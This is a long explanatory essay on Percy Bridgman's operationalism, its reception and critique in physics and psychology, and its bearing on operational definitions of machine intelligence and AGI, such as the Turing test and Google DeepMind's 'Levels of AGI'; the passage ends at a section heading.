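# Bridgman's operationalism and operational definitions of AGI and alignment

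## What Bridgman meant by defining a concept through operations

Operationalism is the doctrine that a concept means no more than the operations people use to measure it. The American physicist Percy Williams Bridgman set it out in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). It spread from physics into philosophy and especially psychology, where many writers called it "operationism". An operation is a specified procedure for applying a concept, such as laying a ruler end to end along a table to measure its length. An operational definition fixes how people apply a term by giving such a procedure and a rule for interpreting its result.

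Operationalism bears on whether terms such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "aligned" mean anything beyond the tests for them. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though researchers dispute the exact definition. An AI system is aligned if its aims and conduct fit what people intend or value, and researchers also dispute which of these should be the standard. A person can propose a test for either property simply as a usable way to find out whether a system has it. This is called operationalizing the concept, and it doesn't require accepting operationalism. An operationalist goes further and holds that having the property just means passing the test.

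### Gauges, units and clocks

Bridgman (1882–1961) was an experimenter who spent his career at Harvard studying matter under very high pressure, work that won him a Nobel Prize in 1946. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he created pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had before him, and every known gauge broke down at such pressures. He therefore had to decide what would count as measuring the pressure before he could know how high it was.

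Kemble and Birch (1970), in *Percy Williams Bridgman*, describe how Bridgman measured high pressures. His primary instrument was a free-piston gauge, in which a known force on a piston of known area balances the push of the fluid, and the pressure is the force divided by the area. For daily work he preferred a coil of manganin wire, an alloy whose electrical resistance changes with pressure, because he could seal the coil inside the apparatus without a leak. Lisell had earlier found that the change was linear up to 4,200 atmospheres, but this did not guarantee that it stayed linear at higher pressures. In 1911 Bridgman built a free-piston gauge that worked up to 13,000 kilograms per square centimetre (one such unit is close to one atmosphere), compared the coil with it, and found that the change was still linear up to at least 12,000. He also fixed a reference point, the pressure at which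 mercury melts at 0 °C. His value was 7,640; a redetermination in 1963 gave 7,715.6, about one percent higher.

It is uncertain how much the gauges explain Bridgman's philosophy. The link is a natural one, but he gave a different account at a London meeting in 1950. According to Whitrow's report, *Operational Analysis and the Nature of Some Physical Concepts* (1950), Bridgman said that operational analysis grew out of his essay on dimensional analysis and was greatly stimulated by a sudden call to lecture on electrodynamics. Dimensional analysis is the technique of drawing conclusions about a physical problem from the units of the quantities involved. Kemble and Birch explain that in his 1922 book on the subject, Bridgman denied that a speed of 60 miles per hour is 60 times the ratio of a mile to an hour, because people can't divide a length by a time, only the numbers they get by measuring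 each. So he was already asking what physicists actually do five years before his better-known book.

Albert Einstein applied the habit to a much larger subject, simultaneity, in his special theory of relativity. Earlier physicists had treated simultaneity as a property of the two events alone. This causes no trouble when the events happen in one place, but judging whether distant events are simultaneous requires a procedure. Einstein's was to send light from each event to the point midway between them and see whether the two beams arrive together.

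Suppose that lightning strikes the front and the back of a moving train and leaves marks on both the carriages and the track. A person on the ground, midway between the marks on the track, sees the two flashes at once and judges the strikes simultaneous. A passenger at the middle of the train is moving toward the light from the front and sees it first. Because the passenger is also midway between the marks on the carriages, and light has the same speed for both observers, the same procedure leads the passenger to judge that the front strike came earlier. The question of whether the strikes were simultaneous has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the procedure and the observer who carries it out.

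Bridgman was impressed that physicists could have seen part of this without any new experiment. Anyone who had asked which operations determine whether distant events are simultaneous would have noticed that an observer takes part in them, and would have allowed that the observer's motion might matter. Working out the size of the effect still required Einstein's theory. Bridgman thought a young science could be excused for needing one such revolution but not a second, so he wanted a way of handling concepts that would make another unnecessary.

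### One sentence, three claims

Isaac Newton had defined absolute time by its properties, saying that it flows evenly and without regard to anything external. Bridgman objected that there is no assurance that anything in nature has those properties. His alternative starts from length. He wrote that we know what we mean by length if we can tell the length of any object, and that measuring it requires performing certain physical operations. The concept of length therefore involves those operations and nothing more, and in general "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations".

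Bridgman moves quickly from a plausible claim, that someone who has no idea how to measure a length has a poor grasp of the word, to a stronger one, that there is nothing to grasp except the measuring. He then extends the stronger claim from length to concepts of every kind. He offers little support for either step beyond the remark that the true meaning of a term lies in what people do with it, not in what they say about it.

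The doctrine also combines three claims that a reader can accept or reject separately. The central claim is that a concept's meaning is the set of operations for applying it. On this view, a company that defined AGI as a certain score on a certain test could not be mistaken in calling a system with that score AGI, because the score would be what the word meant.

Bridgman held that a question has meaning only if it is possible to find operations that would answer it. One of his examples came from the mathematician William Clifford, who had wondered whether everything in the solar system might be changing size in the same proportion as it moves through space. Any measuring rod would change too, so no operation could detect the difference, and Bridgman concluded that the question is meaningless. He also thought the phrase "absolute time" has no meaning, because every procedure for measuring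 time is relative to something, so it would be wrong to say that physicists had looked for absolute time and found that it does not exist. He listed fifteen questions for the reader to test, including whether my sensation of blue is the same as my neighbour's, and he expected many questions about society and philosophy to fail. He allowed that no serious question is wholly without meaning, since the person asking it doubtless had something in mind, but he thought this would often involve fictitious properties like those of Newton's absolute time.

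Finally, Bridgman held that each distinct set of operations defines its own concept and, strictly, should have its own name. Two tests for AGI would then define two properties, and there would be nothing puzzling about a system that passed one and failed the other. Someone could accept that a meaningful concept needs some operation behind it but reject this rule, on the ground that a ruler and a surveyor's telescope measure the same property, length.

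### Length, from the goal post to the electron

Bridgman's main example explains the counting rule, which otherwise looks perverse. To measure a house, or the distance to a goal post 100 metres away, we lay a rod along the line, mark where it ends, move it up to the mark, and count the rod lengths. Even this is complicated, because the rod must be at its standard temperature, or we must correct for the difference. Gravity also distorts a rod held upright, and magnetic or electrical forces may act on it. Physicists leave out other details, such as how fast to move the rod between marks, only because experience so far has shown that they make no difference.

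To measure a moving streetcar, we might jump aboard with the rod and proceed as before, but we can't do that with a star or a particle in a cathode ray. Einstein's procedure for such cases places observers with synchronized clocks throughout the region. The two observers level with the ends of the object at an agreed instant then measure the distance between their positions. Bridgman treats the lengths found by these two procedures as different concepts with the same name. Einstein's length varies with velocity because it depends on simultaneity, and therefore on the observer's motion. As far as anyone had been able to tell, the length measured by riding along with the rod does not vary with velocity.

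A surveyor measures a large piece of land by laying a tape along one base line, then sighting distant points from its ends and reading the angles. The other sides of the triangles are beams of light. Bridgman called the old concept of length "tactual" and this one "optical", and he pointed out that the optical concept relies on the assumption that light travels in straight lines and follows Euclid's geometry.

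Astronomers measure the distance to the Moon without a rod. Bridgman described sighting the Moon from the two ends of the Earth's diameter, which gives them a base line and two angles. They get the third angle, about 1.9 degrees at the Moon, by subtraction, assuming that the three add up to 180 degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a light signal. A pulse takes about 2.56 seconds to reach the Moon and return, or 1.28 seconds each way. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the distance is about 384,000 kilometres. This method uses a clock and depends on a value for the speed of light.

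No one can measure the distance to a star 100,000 light years away by timing a signal's return, since the round trip would take 200,000 years. For the nearer stars, astronomers use parallax, the small shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth moves round the Sun. Beyond the reach of parallax, they assume that the connection between brightness and spectral type found among near stars also holds for remote ones. Bridgman concluded that giving a star's distance is a different kind of statement from giving a goal post's distance, in concept as well as in accuracy.

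To measure smaller and smaller lengths with precision gauge blocks, an experimenter has to remove dirt, then films of moisture, then films of gas, and finally has to work in a vacuum. At about that point, the blocks turn out to consist of atoms and to have no sharp edges, so smaller lengths have to come from theory. Saying that the atomic planes in a crystal are 3 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres apart means that someone got this figure by putting X-ray measurements into an equation from the wave theory of light, not that someone piled up some 33 million planes to make a centimetre. Bridgman found this tolerable because the figure can be checked. The spacing and the crystal's density together give the weight of the atoms, which can be used to predict the densities of other crystals that contain them.

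Physicists of the time gave the electron a diameter of about 10⁻¹³ centimetres, which they got by solving equations derived from the field equations of electrodynamics. It was not known whether those equations hold at so small a scale, and testing them there would require independent measurements of length, which did not exist. Bridgman called this a vicious circle, and thought that at this scale the concept of length fuses with the electrical concepts. *Notes to Operationalism* (Chang, 2019) gives a parallel case from the same book. The statement that an electron comes to rest in 10⁻¹⁸ seconds gets its meaning only from equations that physicists could test only by using such times and distances. Bridgman held that physicists could assign no physical meaning to talk about the inside of an electron.

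### Agreement in the overlap, and what lies beyond it

Physicists use the single word "length" for what many different procedures measure, and Bridgman did not ask them to use a separate word for each. He required that a new procedure give the same numbers as the old one, within experimental error, wherever both can be carried out. He considered this agreement only a "practical justification" for keeping the old name.

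One reason for the caution is that measurements can show agreement only to a certain accuracy. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss measured the angles of a large triangle on the Earth's surface and found that they added up to two right angles, as Euclidean geometry requires. Later experiments by Albert Michelson implied that a sufficiently exact measurement would have found slightly more or less than two right angles, depending on which way the light travelled round the triangle relative to the Earth's rotation. Gauss did not detect this discrepancy because it was smaller than his margin of error.

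Even when two procedures agree, such as measuring across a field with a tape and with a theodolite, their agreement is no evidence about distances where nobody can stretch a tape. Bridgman warns throughout the book that, strictly speaking, a physical concept is defined only within the range where people can carry out its operations. He knew that physicists, himself included, would still make statements about what lies outside that range. He asked them to treat such statements as loose extrapolations that await future experiment, and to keep track of the "joints" where one procedure gives way to another.

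The equation of motion uses the same symbol for distance whether the moving object is a star entering the galaxy or an electron near a nucleus, so the notation doesn't show where the measuring procedure changes or no longer applies. Bridgman wished for equations that would cease to have meaning outside the range of their concepts. Yet he granted that the lack of a cutoff is useful, because known laws usually hold, at least roughly, a little past the tested region, and physicists can make predictions there and check them. He did this with his own manganin coil, building a second gauge to check whether Lisell's line continued rather than just extending it with a ruler.

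### Bridgman's own qualifications

Koch (1993) complained that psychologists had based their reading of Bridgman on little more than the synonymy sentence, taken out of context. Bridgman had already said in the 1927 book that some operations are mental, though many readers took him to demand a laboratory procedure for every term. The concept of mathematical continuity, for instance, consists of the mental steps by which we decide whether a set of magnitudes is continuous. Later he spoke of "paper-and-pencil" operations, which cover calculation and the handling of symbols, and in 1938 he said the most widespread misunderstanding of his method was that it required purely physical operations.

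At the 1950 meeting, Bridgman denied that physics has a sharp line between the instrumental and the mental. The physicist Herbert Dingle disagreed, citing the wavelength of light. A diffraction grating, a plate with fine parallel lines, spreads light according to the equation d sin θ = mλ, where d is the spacing of the lines, θ is the angle at which a spectrum appears and m is the number of that spectrum. Experimenters determine d, θ and m directly, but nobody measures the wavelength λ from crest to crest. Dingle argued that, operationally, the equation means only that d sin θ / m stays constant. According to Whitrow's report, Bridgman replied that λ has an instrumental meaning because the same source of light yields the same λ in quite different experiments.

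The reply draws on a part of the 1927 book that is in some tension with the rule about counting concepts. A construct is a property that people infer from several indicators rather than observe directly. Bridgman's example is the stress inside an elastic solid. Nobody can inspect an interior point without turning it into a surface, so physicists calculate the stress from the forces on the outside. He still called the stress physically real because it is accompanied by effects that are not used in the calculation. The body deforms, a transparent body shows optical effects, and too great a load leaves the piece permanently bent or broken. He refused the same status to the electric field because the only way to detect a field is to put a charge in it and observe the force, which is also how physicists define the field. The atom was invented to explain the fixed proportions in which chemicals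 combine, but independent evidence accumulated until it became, for Bridgman, as real as our hands and feet.

Bridgman takes several distinct procedures that point to the same construct as grounds for calling it real, yet he holds that two procedures for measuring length define two concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his position on theoretical concepts as perhaps not entirely self-consistent, which seems fair. The conflict is milder if the rule that different procedures define different concepts is read as a starting presumption that evidence may overturn. That reading fits his practice better than it fits his statement that a concept is synonymous with its set of operations.

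Bridgman himself came to think the sentence needed softening. In the essay "Operational Analysis" (1938), he wrote that it was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He now said that to know what he meant by a term, one must know the conditions under which he would use it. Measuring is only one of many occasions for using the word "length". On this view, a concept is no longer identical to a procedure, but a speaker must still be able to say when a term applies. In 1953 he told a symposium that he abhorred the word "operationalism" and felt he had created a Frankenstein.

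Bridgman never gave up the view that operations are private. In September 1939 he told a congress at Harvard that the checking and judging that make up scientific understanding are "as private as my toothache", and that no one else could do them for him. He considered someone else's report of a measurement different in kind from a measurement he had made himself. He knew this view was poorly received. *Science: Public or Private?* (Bridgman, 1940), the printed version of the talk, begins by describing his extreme difficulty in getting his meaning across to other people. The view was at least consistent with how he lived. He built much of his own apparatus, and Kemble and Birch quote his advice on drilling a hole a sixteenth of an inch wide through 17 inches of steel, a job he thought easy in seven or eight hours. Most of the philosophers and psychologists who adopted operational definitions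 wanted them for the opposite reason, that anyone can repeat and check a written procedure.

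## Why operationalism was rejected and what survived of it

### The doctrine in psychology

In the 1920s and 1930s, behaviourist psychologists wanted to rid their field of introspection because nobody else can check a person's reports about their own mind. Operationalism suited them because it tied every concept to a repeatable procedure. Its most aggressive promoter was Stanley Smith Stevens, a Harvard psychologist who studied how people perceive tones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that "to experience is, for the purpose of science, to react discriminately". Stevens shared Bridgman's hope of making another Einstein unnecessary, and in 1935 he called operationism "the revolution that will put an end to the possibility of revolutions". Bridgman, however, thought operations were private, and by 1936 he was saying of Stevens, though not publicly, "I have rather washed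 my hands of him."

Stevens's teacher, Edwin Boring, seems to have coined the word "operationism". His best-known sentence, "intelligence is what the tests test", comes from his 1923 article *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, which predates Bridgman's book. Boring offered it as a starting point, which he called narrow and meant to keep only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though out of context it sounds like operationalism at its crudest.

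Boring began extending his narrow definition of intelligence at once. An intelligence test was then a battery of smaller tests, on arithmetic or verbal relations, for example. Scores on the smaller tests did not correlate very highly with one another, but the totals from two whole batteries usually agreed better. Boring argued that each small test draws partly on a special ability and partly on a common factor, and that the special abilities roughly cancel out in the total. He identified intelligence with the common factor and compared it to mechanical power, which people can observe only when it drives a machine. He was now treating intelligence as something underlying the scores, which a strict operationalist could not allow. The narrow definition still let him say that Army surgeons with low scores could be perfectly competent, because the tests measured one ability among many.

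Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, operationalized hunger as the time since the animal last ate. He needed a way to control hunger in his experiments, and he treated the hours without food as a sign of hunger, not as the whole meaning of the word. He did not deny that hunger is also a feeling. Green argues in *Operationism again* that Tolman reversed the doctrine's purpose. Bridgman had wanted to remove concepts that lacked operations, whereas Tolman used operations to make mental terms such as "desire" and "purpose" respectable.

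Psychologists used "operational definition" to mean both a statement of what a concept is and a statement of how to detect it. Even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner wrote, in a paper reprinted in *Cumulative Record*, that nobody could take literally Bridgman's claim that a concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations, and that nobody had produced an equally explicit replacement that worked.

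### Can a test be wrong?

The philosopher Donald Gillies objected in 1972 that operationalism makes it pointless to ask whether a test is valid. A test is valid if it measures the property people say it measures. If the property is, by definition, whatever the test measures, the test can't be invalid. But people sometimes find out that a test isn't valid, so the property must be something more than the result of the test.

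Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe one such discovery. Many psychologists had operationally defined empathy as the ability to predict a person's questionnaire answers after watching that person briefly. A mathematical analysis of the scoring then showed that the results depended on how the judge making the predictions tended to see people in general. A high score was therefore no evidence that the judge had read this particular person well, which psychologists could not have discovered if empathy were nothing but the score.

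A strict operationalist also has trouble explaining what is wrong with an absurd definition. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines someone defining intelligence as the time it takes to run 100 metres. The definition is exact and easy to apply, but we would reject it because running fast isn't what we mean by intelligence. Anyone who doubts a company's definition of AGI as a score on its chosen benchmark can make the same objection.

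An operationalist can answer that validity is really usefulness. Cronbach and Meehl discuss such a proposal by Spiker and McCandless, who wanted to replace validation with statements of how strongly each test predicts other observable things. On this view, the running test is a poor predictor of anything we care about, rather than a false account of intelligence. This works as long as someone has already collected the relevant correlations, but a counsellor often has to forecast what a client will do in a situation where nobody has tried the test. The counsellor then has to reason from an idea of what the test measures, such as anxiety, and from what else is known about anxious people.

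### Concepts without an operation of their own

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, relies on the curvature of space-time, and Bridgman doubted that this concept was connected closely enough with physical experience. In 1949 he accused Einstein of carrying into the general theory the same uncritical attitude that the special theory had exposed. Einstein dismissed the criticism, replying that a physical theory does not need a separate operational test for each of its assertions. If Einstein was right and general relativity is sound, then not every concept in a sound physical theory needs its own operation.

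Bickhard's *The Tragedy of Operationalism* adds the case of quarks, the constituents of protons and neutrons. No experiment has isolated a quark, and current theory predicts that none will, because the energy needed to pull one free is enough to create new quarks that pair up with it. Physicists accept quarks because the theory has passed many tests, beginning with experiments that scattered particles at high energy, but nobody thinks that "quark" means a scattering pattern. Even "soluble" is hard to define operationally. If it means "if someone puts this in water, it dissolves", and "if" has its meaning from formal logic, then anything that is never put in water is soluble.

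Bridgman conceded a good deal at a 1953 symposium in Boston, where he said the operational view would never place "the slightest restriction" on theorists' freedom to explore their own constructions. He asked only that the theory as a whole connect to operations somewhere. The physicist R. B. Lindsay pointed out that this was Einstein's position. The encyclopedia article *Operationalism* (Schlesinger, 1967) reports a further complaint that the weakened demand had become a platitude, because scientists would always have rejected a theory whose concepts had no bearing on anything observable.

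The philosopher Hasok Chang, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on operationalism, argues that the more quantities physicists can measure independently, the more of a theory's claims about how those quantities are related they can check. When a concept has no operation, they lose a chance to find an error in the theory. This seems a good reason to look for operations, but not to call a concept meaningless until someone finds one.

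### One concept or many

Lindsay in 1937, and the philosopher Carl Hempel more fully in 1966, objected to Bridgman's rule that each procedure defines its own concept. Both held that science aims at a simple, unified account of what we observe. A separate concept of temperature for every kind of thermometer would defeat that aim, and Hempel saw no limit to how many concepts the rule would create. He added that scientists often revise their procedures for measuring a quantity as they learn more about the laws that govern it. Anyone who equates the quantity with the old procedure has to say that these scientists are now measuring something else.

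L. J. Russell had taken the point further in 1928, a year after Bridgman's book came out. As Green explains, if a ruler and triangulation give us two concepts of length, then so do two rulers, or two people using the same ruler, or one person using it at two times. Russell also noticed that scientists call some operations better than others, which makes sense only if there is something that the operations measure better or worse.

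Bridgman died before Hempel's book appeared, but he had already argued in his writings that the unity of a concept has to be shown, not assumed. He had a point, since agreement between two methods where both apply does not guarantee that they measure the same thing elsewhere. He also doubted that nature was simple enough for the kind of account Hempel hoped for. Part of the dispute is over whether to assume one concept until the evidence divides it or two until the evidence unites them. But Bridgman's argument does not answer Russell. Nobody treats Monday's length and Tuesday's length as separate concepts awaiting a proof of unity, and it is hard to explain why without an idea of length that is independent of both measurements.

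### What counts as an operation

Henry Margenau, a physicist at Yale, posed a dilemma at the 1953 symposium about what counts as an operation. If operations include thinking and calculating, then any concept that people can reason about has one, and the demand for an operation rules nothing out. If they include only procedures with instruments, the demand rules out mathematics and even counting, which is a mental act and a part of many physical measurements.

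Bridgman tried to allow every kind of operation while preferring instrumental ones, and he never gave a convincing reason for the preference. He said he wanted operations because people can perform them unequivocally, but drawing a geometrical figure meets that standard as well as reading a gauge does. He admitted at the symposium that he had no analysis of what makes an operation suitable. Psychologists were in a worse position because their experiments relied on spoken instructions and answers. They struggled to explain why these deserved more trust than the introspective reports they were trying to exclude.

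One way to avoid the problem is to claim less. Margenau was content with operationalism as an attitude, a habit of turning to instruments wherever feasible. An attitude doesn't need a sharp boundary, but it gives no one grounds to declare a question meaningless. By then Bridgman wanted no more than this himself. At this meeting he disowned operationalism, calling it a Frankenstein and saying that he had "only a historical connection" with it. He said he had only ever advocated the conviction that it is better to analyse things into "doings or happenings" than into objects.

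### Construct validity

Between 1950 and 1954 a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what psychologists should investigate before publishing a test. Its main innovation was construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. Two committee members, Cronbach and Meehl, wrote the paper that explained the idea. They pointed out that a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues won't accept hours since feeding as equivalent to hunger, because an animal's need also depends on how much energy it has used.

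Their main illustration is an imaginary test. Students' scores on it correlate .50 with how much their palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) Using the test to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what the test measures. But if the tester says that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can suggest that it measures academic ambition instead.

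The tester then needs other evidence, and no single result would be convincing alone. In the example, test scores correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, .55 with how much painful shocks disrupt the students' thinking, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores barely correlate with social class, career aims or values, which counts against the suggestion that the test measures ambition.

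Observations are evidence about anxiety only in light of beliefs about what anxiety does and who suffers from it. Cronbach and Meehl called a system of such beliefs, stated as laws, a nomological network. The laws connect constructs such as anxiety to one another and, at some points, to things people can observe. A construct gets its meaning from its place in this network. Cronbach and Meehl accepted the awkward consequence that psychologists, who know few of the laws, do not yet know precisely what anxiety is.

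This gives up some of the firmness that attracted psychologists to operationism. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault, and the result alone doesn't show which. Psychologists can also disagree about the network. If one uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on others and another also includes repressed hostility, the same data may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't.

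People can come to trust a measure more than the standard they first used to judge it. They first told hot from cold by touch, and the mercury thermometer roughly agreed. It then proved more consistent than touch, giving nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why it worked. We now trust the thermometer over touch. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first won acceptance because it tended to agree with schoolteachers' judgments. In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl wrote that if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would now ask what had distorted the teachers' judgment.

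### Operations that converge

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this into a routine check. They asked researchers to measure at least two traits, each with at least two methods that are as different as possible. Measures of the same trait should agree across methods, which is convergent evidence. They should also agree more closely than measures of different traits do, which is discriminant evidence.

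One of their examples uses data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934. Schoolchildren rated one another's honesty and courtesy, and a word-association test also measured both traits. The honesty ratings correlated .74 with the courtesy ratings but only .12 with the word test's honesty score, slightly less than with its courtesy score (.14). The ratings were consistent, with a reliability of .80, so a researcher who had only the ratings might have thought they measured honesty well, when perhaps they mostly reflected which children were popular.

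An assessment of clinical psychologists gave a better result. Staff ratings of the psychologists' assertiveness correlated .71 with ratings by their teammates. Neither group's assertiveness ratings correlated as highly with the other group's ratings of any other trait.

Psychologists call independent procedures that agree in this way converging operations. Campbell and Fiske knowingly departed from Bridgman, who held that two methods define two concepts. They argued that a researcher with a single method cannot separate the trait from the peculiarities of the method. Green agrees that psychologists should take several measures but denies that this rescues operationalism. A thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure round the belly may both read 37, but the match is unimportant because no one thinks they measure the same thing. If a concept is only its operations, there is nothing for the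 operations to converge on. Green seems right. Converging operations have more in common with Bridgman's own argument that the stress inside a solid is real than with his rule that each method defines a separate concept.

### Definitions to start from

Bickhard thinks that talk of converging operations continues the original mistake. Suppose a psychologist believes that one task takes an extra mental step compared with another, and predicts slower responses and more errors. Response times and error counts can test the belief, but neither is what "an extra step" means. He argues that operationalism fails to distinguish between the meaning of a concept, measurement and hypothesis testing. Psychologists trained in operationalism find it hard to notice their own theoretical assumptions, let alone criticize them. He blames it in part for what he sees as the naivety of much psychological theory.

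Bickhard's case is mainly philosophical, and showing how much damage the training does would take a different kind of evidence. It is easier to show that the training continues. Slife, Wright and Yanchar (2016) cite methods textbooks which state that rigorous studies need operationalization and that an operational definition gives a variable its meaning. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, describes the usual lesson, in which students who want to study anger learn that they can't measure it directly, so they measure loudness of voice or blood pressure and call that their operational definition of anger. But anyone who regards blood pressure as an indirect measure of anger already believes that anger is something else. Most teachers of this lesson have dropped Bridgman's doctrine but kept the word "definition", so their students may fall into the confusion Bickhard describes,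 though the lesson doesn't commit them to it.

The philosopher Uljana Feest takes a kinder view of the practice. She reads psychologists who offered operational definitions as "partially and temporarily" specifying how they used a term, by saying what they would count as a sign of the thing they were studying. She gave Sutton (2025), in *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, the example of implicit memory. A priming test measures how an earlier experience affects what people do later, without asking them to recall it. Under some conditions, people did badly on ordinary memory tests but well on priming tests, which gave psychologists reason to suspect a distinct kind of memory when they knew little else about it. Defining it as what priming tests reveal let them start studying it, and that research could lead to other tests.

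This describes Boring and Tolman more accurately than the usual caricature does. It also means researchers must judge when a first definition has served its purpose, which requires the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl described.

### Wedgwood's clay

Chang defends operationalism as a discipline for extending a concept into conditions where the usual way of measuring it stops working. His example is the English potter Josiah Wedgwood, who in the eighteenth century wanted to know how hot his kilns were. No existing thermometer worked at those temperatures, because mercury boils away and glass melts. Wedgwood had noticed that clay shrinks in great heat, so he based a new scale on the shrinkage, with zero at red heat, and assumed that shrinkage was proportional to the temperature above that point.

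Wedgwood's clay scale had no connection with the mercury scale, since it began above the boiling point of mercury. Under Bridgman's rule for counting concepts, Wedgwood could have kept two separate concepts, one for clay and another for mercury. But people wanted to know what his degrees meant in Fahrenheit, so he converted them using silver, which expands with heat over a range that overlaps the top of the mercury scale and the bottom of the clay scale. The conversion gave his air-furnace a temperature of 21,877°F, more than twice that of the surface of the Sun.

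Chang asks why everyone assumed that clay and mercury measured the same property, long before there was an agreed theory of temperature. He answers that people already knew how to do many things with heat besides measure it. They brought an object to kiln temperatures by heating it for longer in the ordinary way, and it cooled in the ordinary way when they took it out. They expected more fuel to produce more heat. These are operations too, and they gave "temperature" a meaning inside the kiln before anyone could measure it reliably there.

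They also gave people reason to say that Wedgwood's numbers were wrong. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that, by these figures, silver melts at four and a half times the temperature of red heat. Every practical chemist knew from ruined crucibles that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red, and that melting it takes too little extra fuel or draught to account for such a difference.

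Chang advises setting up several well-defined procedures in the new range and checking them at each step against one another and against the old ones. He presents this as a way to get as much unity as nature allows, the opposite of the fragmentation Hempel feared. It requires giving up the claim that a concept is synonymous with the operations for measuring it, since the chemists' knowledge of crucibles and fuel was not a measurement of temperature. Wedgwood had linked his clay scale to the mercury scale through an overlap, much as Bridgman would have required, but the overlap lay at the bottom of the clay scale, so it could not show whether clay kept shrinking in proportion to temperature higher up.

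## Operational definitions of machine intelligence and AGI

### The imitation game

The English mathematician Alan Turing began his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* by asking whether machines can think. He thought the question too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with one based on a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who types questions to both and tries to identify the woman. The woman tries to help the interrogator, while the man tries to mislead them. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In most later versions, known as the Turing test, the interrogator only has to tell a machine from a person.

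Turing did not cite Bridgman, but he did what Bridgman recommended: he replaced a question that nobody knew how to settle with one that a procedure could settle. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, describes the imitation game as an operational definition of thinking. The philosopher Jack Copeland disagrees, and Turing's text supports him. Turing granted that a machine might do something we ought to call thinking and still lose the game, because its thinking was very unlike ours. That could not happen if thinking meant success at the game. Copeland concludes that Turing took success to be sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so the game does not define thinking. Turing also said in a 1952 BBC discussion that he did not want to define thinking.

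Diane Proudfoot, another philosopher, starts from Turing's 1948 remark that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. She argues that he thought of intelligence somewhat as many philosophers think of colour. On this view, a machine is intelligent if it seems so to an average interrogator in the game, just as a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in good light. Her reading makes the procedure part of the concept again, so it is closer to Hodges's reading than Copeland's is, but it rests heavily on the 1948 remark. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, calls the game an "operational substitute" for Turing's first question. This seems the best description, since a substitute need not mean the same as what it replaces.

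Ned Block argued in 1981 that passing the Turing test is not sufficient for intelligence. People type at a limited speed, so the number of sensible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagined programmers who list them all and a machine that looks up the conversation so far and types the next line from the list. The machine would pass an hour-long test, but all the intelligence in its answers would be the programmers'. Nobody could build it, because the list would not fit in any physical memory. The example still counts against defining thinking as passing the test, because a definition has to hold for imaginary machines too. But passing could still be evidence of thinking in real machines, which can't work from such a list.

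A different problem with the Turing test is that real interrogators evidently respond to something other than the machine's ability. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had each interrogator hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then choose the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators chose it over the real person 73 percent of the time. Without the persona, they chose it a little over a third of the time, so a few lines of instruction changed the verdict. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable model. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had already complained that the test often shows how easy people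 are to fool.

### Levels without a benchmark

Morris and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, wanted a definition of AGI that researchers could operationalize. They reviewed nine earlier definitions, including the Turing test and the one in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They drew six principles from these, the first of which is to focus on "capabilities, not processes". By this principle, a system can count as AGI without being conscious or understanding things as people do. Block's machine would not be much of a problem for their definition, because they set aside the question of whether a machine thinks.

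"Levels of AGI" classifies systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A narrow system does one clearly defined set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. There are five levels of performance above "No AI". An "Emerging" system is equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Deep Blue, the chess computer, was Exceptional but narrow. The paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI in September 2023, because they were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays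 and simple coding, but not at most.

Despite their apparent precision, nobody can apply the percentiles to general systems without knowing which tasks to use, how many of them a system must master and whether any are compulsory. Morris and colleagues did not settle these questions or propose a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule).

The omission matters more for affirming that a system has reached a level than for denying it. A critic can deny it by finding things that people can typically do and the system can't, but testers would need a broad benchmark to affirm it. Morris and colleagues wanted a "living" benchmark, to which testers keep adding tasks. Under Bridgman's operationalism, AGI would be synonymous with passing the benchmark, so every new task would change what the word meant. Morris and colleagues, whose paper does not mention Bridgman, instead treat new tasks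 as further samples of an ability that people already have in mind.

### Faculties, scores and learning

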